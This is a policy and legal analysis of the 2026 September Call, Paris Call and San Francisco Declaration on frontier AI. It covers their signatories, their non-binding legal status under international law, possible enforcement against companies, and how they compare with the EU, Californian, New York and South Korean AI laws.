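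Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Her signature does not add the EU's 27 member states to the list. Only eight of them were on it at the launch, and those missing included France, Italy, Poland, Sweden and Austria.

Most of the confusion over numbers comes from von der Leyen's name and the second Finnish one. The Finnish-language release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries, which is right except that von der Leyen did not represent a country. The Egyptian outlet Elbalad News also gave 20 countries in *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Hindustan Times correctly wrote of 22 political leaders, but a careless reader can easily mistake that for 22 countries.

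Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. Without von der Leyen, the launch list had 21 names, but two were Finns, so it covered 20 countries. Stanciuc used a copy the Dutch government published on 22 September, so another country could have joined overnight, but it seems more likely that Finland was counted twice. Two French trade publications wrote of "more than 20" countries, which was at least one too many on launch day. The safe wording is "20 countries and the president of the European Commission, at launch".

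The Finnish page dates from the same day, so it cannot show who joined later. The Norwegian government, as co-organiser, is the other official source to check. France had not joined in the first three days. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported its absence on 23 September, and a day later ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) said France had "not yet" signed. A claim that France or Austria signed after that needs support from a dated official list.

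### Why France and Britain were missing in September

Støre and Stubb recruited other leaders directly, at least in part by text message, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου* ("The 'group chat' of the world's powerful"), a Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting. They did not hold a summit to negotiate the text. Støre said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes that Canada would join. Carney had already proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits for AI.

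When leaders assemble a list this way, a government's absence is weak evidence that it opposed the text. Some governments may have heard about the Call late, or needed more than a few days to clear a text. Officials had a long time to prepare the February 2025 summit statement, which covered a less contentious subject, and the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has more than 45 countries, including China and India.

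France does not seem to have explained why it didn't sign. Le Monde Informatique warned readers not to mistake a missing signature for opposition to the principle, and noted that the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. ChannelNews suggested that France might want to start its own text rather than just sign somebody else's. Later events support that guess. On 23 September, two days after the launch, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told a French-initiated UN Security Council meeting on AI that he wanted to strengthen safeguards without delay and organise world governance of AI. Seven weeks later, Macron had his own declaration.

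Britain had a similar motive. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would rather develop AI safety standards through the G20, the group of large rich and emerging economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. Neither country rejected what Stubb and Støre were asking for. But when three sets of governments each want to lead, companies face three processes with different members and can pick the least demanding.

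### Six governments or nine in Paris

The official lists of Paris Call signatories conflict. On the evening of 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's page listed six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next morning, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and stated that all nine had signed on the Monday.

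The attendance list helps explain why the Dutch list has nine governments and the Canadian list has six. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that, according to the French presidency, leaders of eight countries joined Macron's meeting. They were the five governments besides France on the Canadian list, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Al Bayan gave the same six signatories as Canada. So Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom were at the meeting but not among the first to sign, and the Dutch list consists of the eight guests and France.

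Perhaps the three signed late on Monday, after the Canadians last changed their page. They had written that the list was "being updated", so they expected more names. Or perhaps an official in The Hague mistook the guest list for the list of signatories.

The British and Japanese accounts of the meeting, as Libnanews reported them, don't establish whether either country signed. Downing Street confirmed that Burnham took part and had offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. Takaichi described what she had told the others. Libnanews mentions no signature by either leader, although it reports that Stubb confirmed Finland's support for the declaration.

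A late signature is somewhat more likely than a clerical error, because the Dutch list is newer and a foreign ministry would normally get it from the organisers. Until the British and Japanese governments confirm that they signed, it is safest to count six signatures as certain and three as probable, and to cite the Dutch page for the three. If Japan did sign, Takaichi's remark that states may supervise models in different ways is a fair guide to how her government reads the text.

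Five governments signed both declarations, whichever Paris list is right: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The other 15 September signatories, including Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore, did not sign the Paris Call. None of the 15 had a leader at the meeting, and every September signatory that did have one there also signed in Paris, so the shorter list doesn't show that support had collapsed. No EU official was on the attendance list either, which is odd because the EU has the most developed AI law among the participants' regions.

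According to the launch list and the Paris lists, 21 countries have signed at least one of the two declarations, or 24 if the Dutch list is right.

### The companies that signed and the ones that did not

The Canadian list has ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list has nine of them, leaving out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. There is no sign that Sakana withdrew. The Dutch ministry also left out all four civil society signatories, so a name missing from its page is weak evidence that a signatory withdrew.

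Those four are LawZero, the research organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management; AI Safety Connect, which brings officials and researchers together; and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute. They are the only signatories that are neither companies nor governments. CeSIA, the French group that called the text too weak, did not sign.

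Few of the ten AI companies that signed work at the frontier, so the number can make industry support look broader than it is. Black Forest Labs is known for image models and Synthesia for video presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most important signatories for a text about frontier models. Microsoft also signed, but it is some way behind them as a developer.

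The most important company missing is Google, which is at the front of the field with those two. Meta did not sign either, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, an article on the Canadian technology site BetaKit. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer is on the list.

Neither Google nor Meta seems to have given a reason for not signing. They probably don't object to pledges in general, because both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Both were also included in the discussion, since the heads of Google DeepMind and of Meta's AI work attended the G7 lunch in June that led up to the Paris Call, according to an Associated Press report published by KSAT, *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). They may still sign. Until they do, the public repository of test results promised in Paris would have a large gap,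 since readers could compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's but not with Google's.

Four of the ten companies are American, although the US government did not join the Paris Call. Those four have made a promise to foreign governments, and the US government has no stake in objecting if they break it.

### Who has developers and who has testers

The signatories also differ in how much they can find out on their own. A government with a developer on its territory can summon people from the company, and a government with a testing institute can check some of what developers tell it.

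Several Paris signatories have a domestic AI developer, though none of these firms matches the American leaders. Canada has Cohere and France has Mistral AI. On the Dutch list, Japan has Sakana AI, and the United Kingdom has Synthesia and the headquarters of American-owned Google DeepMind. Germany, a September signatory, has Black Forest Labs. Italy has Domyn but signed neither declaration. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, acknowledged the gap at the G7 meeting in June when he urged democracies to produce the world's second most capable AI as well as the first, implying that China now holds second place.

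Testing institutes are spread a little differently. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote in 2024 that Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had set up AI safety institutes since the Bletchley summit, and that the EU had given its new AI Office a safety unit. Canada, France and Australia have since created institutes too. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers agreed to explore sharing testing practices between the British institute and AI Norway, a Norwegian national body.

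Canada is the only September signatory that clearly has both a known developer and an institute. The Paris signatories include two such countries, Canada and France, or four if Japan and Britain signed. So although the Paris list is much shorter than the September one, its signatories have more technical capacity.

Many of the other signatories, such as Bahrain, Iceland, Latvia, Moldova and Sierra Leone, appear to have neither a developer of advanced models nor a body that could test one. Reporter.gr wrote more bluntly that the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards are mostly consumers of AI. They can be criticized for proposing rules for other countries' companies, but they would also bear the damage if a model escaped control.

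### What the absent governments have said

The United States has stated its position most clearly. On 22 September, the day after the launch, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country would reject any globalist plan to control AI, according to Reporter.gr. The next day Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN that rapid progress was no reason to stop developing AI or to constrain it with new global governance structures. Støre, in the same account, summed up the American view by saying that nothing mattered to Trump except beating China.

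Both American statements are aimed at the third demand of the September Call, for an international institution. Neither, as reported, is an argument against testing models or telling other countries about accidents. The administration's other actions also suggest that it objects to the forum more than to the subject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris talks, though the United States did not sign. That month he also said that American and Chinese officials would use a summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, the American broadcaster VOA reported, citing Reuters. In September, Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, had already discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working by mid-November.

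The American government is negotiating a version of the incident warnings that the Paris signatories want with the one country it regards as a rival. Such a channel could be valuable in a crisis, but it would not help Norway or Kenya unless one of the two powers passed the warning on.

Washington has also shown that it will restrict frontier models when it sees a reason. Its June directive against Anthropic targeted foreign nationals' use of the company's newest models. KSAT reported that Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, but called their response "strictly nationalist". An administration that acts this way has little incentive to share such decisions with other governments.

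China has not publicly explained its absence, and Elbalad News pointed out that the organisers of the September Call did not explain it either. The closest China has come to stating a position was in November, when foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said of a different, American-led declaration that the technology should benefit all of humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed groups. That can't explain why China stayed off the September Call, which is open to any country's leader and already has signatories as different as Kazakhstan and Denmark. China may not want outsiders to evaluate its models.

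India has been silent too. It signed the Paris summit statement in 2025, hosted the New Delhi summit in 2026 and joined the Americans' declaration in November, so it isn't generally reluctant to sign texts about AI. Those texts were about spreading the benefits of AI and securing its supplies, while the two it hasn't signed are about controlling the most capable models. This could be deliberate, or India could be waiting to see who else joins.

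### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. All of them take part in Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025.

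The declaration is about the supplies and networks that AI depends on. According to VOA, the signatories want coordinated action against economic coercion and "non-market policies and practices", a phrase that Western governments generally use about China. They pledge to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect ports, power, communications and computer networks. Anews reported that they also agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. In these accounts, security means protecting the technology from rivals and thieves. They don't mention protecting the public from the models themselves, which is the subject of the other two declarations.

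| Governments | September Call (launch list) | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Expected |
| Germany, European Commission | Yes | No | Expected |
| Australia, Singapore, UAE | Yes | No | Yes |
| Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye | Yes | No | No |
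| France | No | Yes | No |
| Japan, United Kingdom | No | On the Dutch list only | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | No | On the Dutch list only | No |
| United States, India, Israel, Qatar, South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |

Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed the September Call and then, eight weeks later, an American text, although Trump had dismissed global control of AI in the meantime. The two positions are compatible, since a country can want both secure chip supplies and outside testing of models. But signing both is evidence against the idea that the September signatories are a bloc resisting Washington. These three, at least, seem to want international oversight only if it doesn't harm their relations with the United States. After the June directive, that is prudent for any country that relies on American models. It probably means that they would be reluctant to enforce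 anything against an American company if the White House objected.

More of the September group may follow them. According to Anews, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week. No public confirmation of his forecast seems to have followed. If the Dutch did sign, theirs would be the first government to sign all three declarations.

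## How to tell whether a declaration is legally binding

Whether a declaration is legally binding depends on whether its signatories intended to bind themselves in law, not on its title. A head of government can place a country under a legal duty by signing a single page. Judges have treated the minutes of a meeting as binding, and they have refused to treat a document called a convention as a treaty. The word "call" in the titles of the two 2026 declarations therefore does not determine whether they are binding.

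### What makes a text a treaty

The usual definition of a treaty comes from Article 2 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It covers international agreements between states that are in writing and governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A signature alone can bind a state if the states involved intended it to. Presidents, heads of government and foreign ministers can sign without showing special authority. Everyone who signed the September Call on behalf of a country held one of these offices, and the Paris lists name heads of state and government, so the signatories had the power to make a treaty if they wanted one.

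Deciding whether international law governs an agreement is difficult because governments make many written agreements that they intend to be only political. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, asks whether the governments intended to create legal rights and duties. It infers this from what they wrote and did.

In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the ICJ held that a joint communiqué can be a binding agreement, depending on its actual terms and the circumstances in which the governments wrote it. The case concerned an unsigned communiqué that the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey issued after meeting in Brussels in 1975, in which they "decided" that the Court should resolve their dispute over the Aegean seabed. Greece then took the case to the Court alone and cited the communiqué as Turkey's consent. The judges examined the diplomatic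 exchanges before and after the meeting and found that Turkey had expected the two countries to go to court together, on terms they had yet to negotiate. The communiqué therefore did not allow Greece to sue alone.

Bahrain made a similar argument and lost. In 1990, its foreign minister signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha with his Qatari and Saudi counterparts. The minutes recorded that Bahrain's dispute with Qatar over islands and sea boundaries could go to the ICJ after a last period of Saudi mediation. When Qatar sued, the minister said he had meant only to record a political understanding. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the court held that the minutes listed commitments the governments had accepted, and that a minister who signs such a text cannot later say he meant something else. A government therefore cannot rely on a private intention if the document shows a different one.

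A ratification clause is good evidence that a text is a treaty, and so is a clause that sets when the agreement enters into force. Under a ratification clause, each state has to confirm its signature later, usually after a vote in parliament. The UN Charter also requires members to register their treaties with the UN.

None of these clues is decisive alone. Some treaties bind on signature and need no ratification. Qatar registered the Doha minutes six months late, and the Court held that this did not affect their validity. In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), the judges found that a "memorandum of understanding" was a treaty, although governments often give that title to non-binding texts. The memorandum had a clause on entry into force, Kenya had registered it, and Somalia had not objected for almost five years.

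A state can also bind itself without any agreement. In 1974 France's president and ministers said publicly that France's upcoming nuclear tests over the South Pacific would be its last in the atmosphere. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), brought by Australia and New Zealand, the ICJ held that a public promise creates a legal duty if the state means to be bound by it, even when no other state accepts it or gives anything in return. The court added that it would read such promises narrowly. In *Frontier Dispute* (1986), it declined to hold Mali to a remark its president had made to a journalist, partly because Mali and its neighbour could have made an ordinary agreement.

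### The International Law Commission's draft method

The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, is now turning such rulings into a method that officials can use. In May 2026 its drafting committee worked out five draft conclusions about non-binding agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained them to the full Commission on 5 June as the committee's chair. The method has four steps:

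1. Look for a sentence in which the participants state whether the text binds them. A sentence saying that it does not is "normally sufficient", unless other clauses contradict it.
2. If there is no such sentence, work out the participants' common intention from other evidence, including how they adopted the text and what they did afterwards.
3. Weigh all this evidence together, because no single item is enough.
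4. Repeat the exercise for each text, whatever its label.

The commissioners disagreed about how much weight to give a clause saying that a text is non-binding. One view was that the clause should create a presumption that the text is not binding. Other members objected that governments could then escape every legal duty in a text by adding the clause. They also argued against inferring that a text is binding merely because it lacks such a clause. Both 2026 declarations lack one.

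The conclusions are provisional, and the Commission will not discuss the detailed list of clues until a later session. According to a United Nations record of the Commission's discussions, the ICJ's judgment of 19 May 2025 in *Gabon/Equatorial Guinea* seemed to confirm the approach. The Court refused to treat a document known as the Bata Convention as a treaty. But Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, reports that several commissioners, including Fife, warned against applying the ruling too widely. The main question there was whether the document was a treaty or only a draft of one.

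### The September Call

The September Call hardly needs the full method, because its operative words are "call for" and its signatories do not promise anything. Mathias Forteau, who leads the Commission's work on the subject, recalls in his second report for the United Nations that he proposed in 2024 to study only texts with an undertaking to do something, and to leave out those that merely state facts or positions. Under that approach, the September Call might not count even as a non-binding agreement. The Finnish president's office used the words *vetoomus* and *vädjan* for its Finnish and Swedish versions, and both mean an appeal or plea.

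The signatories did not make an agreement with each other, even though they are governments and two of their three demands are addressed to governments. A prime minister who calls on all states to share incident reports and then refuses to share any would look foolish, but she would not have broken an agreement, because nobody exchanged promises with her.

*Nuclear Tests* does not support treating the September declaration as binding either. The French statements bound France because ministers had said exactly what France would stop doing and when, whereas no September signatory said what their own country would do.

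An early Jakarta Post report opened by saying that leaders of more than 20 countries had "urged binding safety measures", but the September Call does not contain the word "binding". The reporter may have taken it from "mandatory", which the Call uses for tests within protocols that companies write for themselves. The article later summarised the demands accurately, but someone who read only the first line could have wrongly concluded that the leaders had explicitly asked for binding law, or that they had made some. The Hindustan Times avoided both misreadings by adding that the statement was not itself a binding regulation.

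### The Paris Call

The Paris Call is a closer case, because governments do make promises in it. They "commit to offer" channels for whistleblowers, and they join companies in agreeing to publish evaluation results. A lawyer arguing that it binds them would start with *Qatar v. Bahrain*, where the judges also considered a signed list of commitments. Global News's description of the text as a "non-binding communiqué" doesn't settle its legal status, and neither would a government's.

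| Clue | September Call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence on whether the text binds | None | None |
| Main verbs | "call for" | "commit", "agree", "recognize" |
| Ratification or entry into force | None | None |
| Way to settle disputes or withdraw | None | None |
| Who signed besides states | President of the European Commission | Companies, and civil society groups on the Canadian list |
| How governments filed it | News (Finland) | Press release (France), diplomatic statement (Netherlands), statement (Canada) |

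The missing clauses are only moderate evidence that a declaration is not binding, since short treaties can omit them, and the mix of signatories is stronger evidence. In the Paris Call, "we" covers France, OpenAI and, on the list from the Prime Minister of Canada, a French foreign policy institute. Companies and institutes cannot be parties to a treaty. In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* (1952), the ICJ held that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was only a contract, even though the British government had helped to bring it about. The governments in Paris could still have made a treaty among themselves within the same document, but they would have had to separate their duties to one another from the other signatories' duties, and for most of the text they did not.

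The governments also did not settle on one exact wording. States making a treaty normally agree on an authentic text, so that everyone knows which words bind them. Yet Canada's copy of the Paris Call lacks the word "verification". Governments would probably not have accepted that discrepancy if they had thought they were taking on legal duties.

In 2015 the arbitrators in the case between the Philippines and China ruled on a similar text, the declaration on conduct in the South China Sea that China and the ten states of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations signed in 2002. They found that it was a political document, even though it was formal, foreign ministers had signed it and it contained words such as "undertake". They reached this finding partly because the governments had mostly repeated existing duties in it and had described it as political at the time. The Paris Call is less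 formal, and several of its clauses are weaker.

The whistleblower promise could perhaps bind each government separately, as France's promise bound France in *Nuclear Tests*. Heads of state and government made it publicly, but it is far less precise than the French promise. A government could argue for years over what counts as a "secure" channel or a "systemic" risk, and a judge who reads such promises narrowly would probably accept the argument. The governments were also meeting in person and could have written an ordinary agreement if they had wanted legal duties. The judges in Mali's case made a similar point about the states in that dispute.

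The Paris Call is therefore almost certainly a political commitment, though later conduct could change that assessment. If several signatories registered the text with the UN, or accused one another of breaching international law, a court would have to take that into account. Action by one government alone would matter much less, because the others could object.

### "Commit to ensure strict compliance"

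The joint promise in the Paris Call to "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" is the phrase most likely to mislead a reader. In a treaty, "ensure" can create a legal duty. In 2011 an international tribunal advised on what states must do to "ensure" that private companies mining the deep seabed follow the rules. It found that states must take reasonable care, which includes passing and enforcing suitable laws, but do not have to guarantee the result.

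Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the Paris phrase did bind its signatories. Its effect would depend on what the national authority had already done:

- **The authority has set a compulsory standard.** The company already has to obey it. The new element would be a duty that the government owed to the other signatories to enforce its own law properly.
- **The authority has recognised a voluntary standard.** The phrase would add most here, because companies that could have ignored the standard would have promised to follow it strictly.
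- **The authority has done neither.** Nobody would have anything to comply with, so the phrase would add nothing.

A signatory might reply to the last point that a government cannot honestly promise strict compliance with "rigorous" standards and then decline to have any. That is a fair political criticism but a weak legal argument, because the signatories wrote about standards that authorities have "established or recognized" and could easily have added that each government would establish some. Santalova reports that two members of the Commission, from Vietnam and China, pointed out that a non-binding agreement can refer to existing legal duties without creating new ones. The Paris phrase reads most naturally in that way, with the duty coming from national law.

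Governments sometimes include one binding promise in an otherwise non-binding text. Santalova gives two examples from agreements against piracy and other crime at sea, the Yaoundé Code of Conduct and the Jeddah Amendment. In each, the governments stated that only one provision was binding, on mutual assistance in one agreement and on consultations in the other. The Paris signatories made no such exception. They also gave the promise to everyone at once, although a research group cannot ensure that OpenAI complies with anything.

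The vagueness may have been deliberate. Officials at a Council of Europe meeting on non-binding texts discussed "constructive ambiguity", wording that each side can read in its own way. Governments can sign the Paris phrase whether they plan strict rules or none, and those that plan strict rules can cite it in support of them.

### When someone could enforce a company's signature

A company that signs the Paris Call does not take on a duty under international law. The Commission's drafters deliberately avoided wording that might have extended their project to private entities. BetaKit noted that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments. But national law sometimes protects customers and investors who rely on what a company tells them, including through public promises.

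**Consumer protection.** In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million after the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One of the charges was that Google had wrongly claimed to follow an advertising industry code. The FTC had an advantage in that case because Google had promised in an earlier settlement not to misrepresent its compliance with such codes.

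Under the European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader misleads consumers if it tells them it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it. The commitment must be firm and "capable of being verified", and the breach must be likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy.

By that standard, the developers' promise in the Paris Call to install shutdown mechanisms is the easiest to enforce, because it is fairly firm and an inspector could check whether the mechanism exists. The promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" would probably fail. Either way, a regulator would have to show that the company used its signature to sell something and that buyers cared, so a developer that never mentions the Paris Call to its customers runs little risk.

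American securities law bars companies from misleading investors about facts that matter to them. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that safety was a priority and cited favourable accident figures. Then, in 2010, an explosion at one of its West Virginia mines killed 29 people, and its share price fell. Investors sued, a federal judge allowed the lawsuit to proceed, and the case settled for $265 million.

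Investors in Hewlett-Packard argued that the company had misled them by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was breaking it. In 2017 an appeals court rejected the claim and described such codes as aspirational.

Most of the Paris Call is closer to Hewlett-Packard's code. A developer that "recognizes the importance" of real-time monitoring has not made a claim that investors could check. It risks a fraud claim if it later reports that it has installed the monitoring when it has not. Microsoft is the most obvious target among the signatories because its shares trade publicly, though American fraud rules also cover private share sales.

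A company can make a public promise binding by writing it as a contract. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and trade unions signed an accord on factory safety that let either side take the other to arbitration. The unions brought cases against two brands for being too slow to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

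Wal-Mart had only a code of conduct for its suppliers. When workers at some of those suppliers sued over working conditions, an American appeals court ruled in 2009 that Wal-Mart had reserved the right to inspect the factories but had never promised the workers to inspect them.

The Paris Call is much closer to Wal-Mart's code than to the Bangladesh accord because the developers do not name anyone who may enforce their promises, and they agree to no arbitration or compensation. An evaluator whom OpenAI turned away would have to persuade a court that the company had made a promise to evaluators in particular. A government that wanted a stronger claim could copy the shutdown promise into its next contract to buy AI services.

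Under all three routes, a company is easier to sue the more exactly it describes what it will do, so its lawyers will prefer vague words such as "appropriate". This perverse incentive may explain some of the hedges in the Paris Call, though no public drafting record shows who asked for them.

### Why governments choose texts that do not bind

Governments choose non-binding agreements mainly because they are flexible, as the Argentine commissioner Oyarzabal (2024) told the International Law Commission. In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson argued that leaders can conclude informal agreements quickly, without a public fight over ratification, and can easily change or drop them. He thought the same features made such agreements less reliable. The September Call fits his description well, since leaders joined it by text message, one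 of them in ten minutes.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that non-binding terms suit problems governments do not yet understand, because governments can learn more before they commit themselves. This is the best reason for using such terms on AI, since a treaty drafted around the frontier models of 2023 would already need rewriting.

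Other scholars think nonbinding agreements let governments act with too little oversight. In *The Redundancy of Soft Law* (1996), the Dutch lawyer Jan Klabbers argued that a norm is either law or not, that judges must eventually choose, and that "soft law" mostly helps governments use power without legal control. Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway studied American practice in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023) and found that officials made many important nonbinding agreements with little oversight from Congress or the public.

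The EU's Court of Justice limited this freedom a little in 2016, when it ruled that the European Commission could not sign even a non-binding agreement with Switzerland without the approval of the member states' governments in the Council.

The 2026 declarations largely avoid the objection about secrecy because anyone can read them. The objection about control is harder to answer. A leader who signs the Paris Call can tell voters that something has happened on AI safety without any parliament having to examine whether it has. Still, the realistic alternative in November 2026 was probably no text at all. In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), Kal Raustiala distinguished an agreement's legal form from how much it demands and how closely anyone monitors compliance. A non-binding text with good monitoring can therefore change more than a treaty that nobody monitors. On that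 view, critics of the Paris Call should worry less about its legal status than about the fact that nobody monitors its signatories.

A text that doesn't bind can still have consequences, as the Commission's first report for the United Nations stressed. The most immediate is damage to reputation. If a government breaks its word, others may demand more from it next time, but only if they can see the breach. Everyone will notice if the promised public repository never appears, while a company can give evaluators poor access without it becoming public.

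Non-binding texts can also affect how judges read binding ones. Fife noted that an agreement need not be binding to count as later practice in interpreting a treaty. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the ICJ accepted that non-binding resolutions of the International Whaling Commission could help interpret the whaling treaty, but refused to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as evidence of what Japan had agreed to. Judges could likewise use the Paris Call to interpret what France or Canada had accepted under a related treaty, but could hardly use it against the United States or China.

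A non-binding text can also serve as the first draft of a treaty. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on what states should tell one another after a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. The Soviet Union said nothing for two days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. Governments then used the guidelines to draft a binding convention on early notification, which they adopted that September.

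## How the promises compare with laws already in force

When OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, European and Californian law already required both to assess their models' risks and report serious incidents. For such companies, much of the text repeats existing duties in weaker words. But existing laws don't cover everything the declarations call for. For instance, no law in force requires a frontier developer to build a shutdown mechanism, and none creates the international institution that the September signatories wanted.

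### Which laws apply, and to which models

The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding of these laws. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model falls in this group by default if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. Developers from any country must comply if they put such a model on the EU market, so Google and Meta are subject to the Act although neither signed the Paris Call.

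In July 2025, independent experts finished a code of practice that explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show the Commission that it meets the duties in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines. The Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would postpone some of the Act's other rules but leave the duties for frontier developers in place.

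California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU figure, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a presidential order cannot repeal a state law. California was still working out how to implement SB 53 in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argued that the state's choices would affect how other states and countries govern AI.

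New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite removed the original bill's ban on developers releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have gone further than anything in the two declarations. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

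By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the publication Transformer, all three would let the government block dangerous models while leaving stronger state laws in place.

South Korea signed neither declaration, but its AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. The act's safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 calculations, including foreign companies' systems that affect Korean users. The government has promised to wait at least a year before fining companies.

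The only treaty in this comparison is the convention on AI that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted in May 2024. States that ratify it must identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each state can largely choose how to deal with private companies, and the convention sets no fines. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states, to enter into force. It had not reached that number by early 2026, and the Council of Europe's treaty list shows its current status. Canada, Norway, Britain, the United States and the EU have signed the convention, but signing alone does not bind them to it.

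Apart from the convention, these laws settle how to decide whether a model counts as a frontier model, which both declarations left open. Counting calculations is a crude test, because a developer can make a smaller model more capable with better data or by giving it longer to work on a problem. But it prevents a company from deciding for itself that its model is exempt.

| Demand | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
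|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Required; under the code, a report goes to the regulator before release | Large developers publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time of release | Close to California's | Developers assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life |
| Outside evaluation | Required by the code, with exceptions; the Commission can also evaluate models itself | Developers disclose how far outsiders took part | Close to California's | No specific duty |
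| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Developers must monitor and respond to incidents; no fixed deadline for reports |
| Shutdown | No duty to build a mechanism; the Commission can take a model off the market | None | None | No duty to build a mechanism; the ministry can order a company to stop a violation |
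| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won, roughly $20,000 |

### Testing before release

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming. Before releasing a model, signatories of the code must also send a report on its risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a company can release the model on schedule and contest any objections afterwards.

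The code also covers what a company must do after a bad result, which both declarations left out. A developer must decide in advance how much risk it would accept, and it may go ahead only if the model stays within that limit. Since the developer chooses the limit, this is well short of the shared red lines that CeSIA wants. Still, a company that released a model in breach of its own limit would have to explain itself to a regulator that can fine it.

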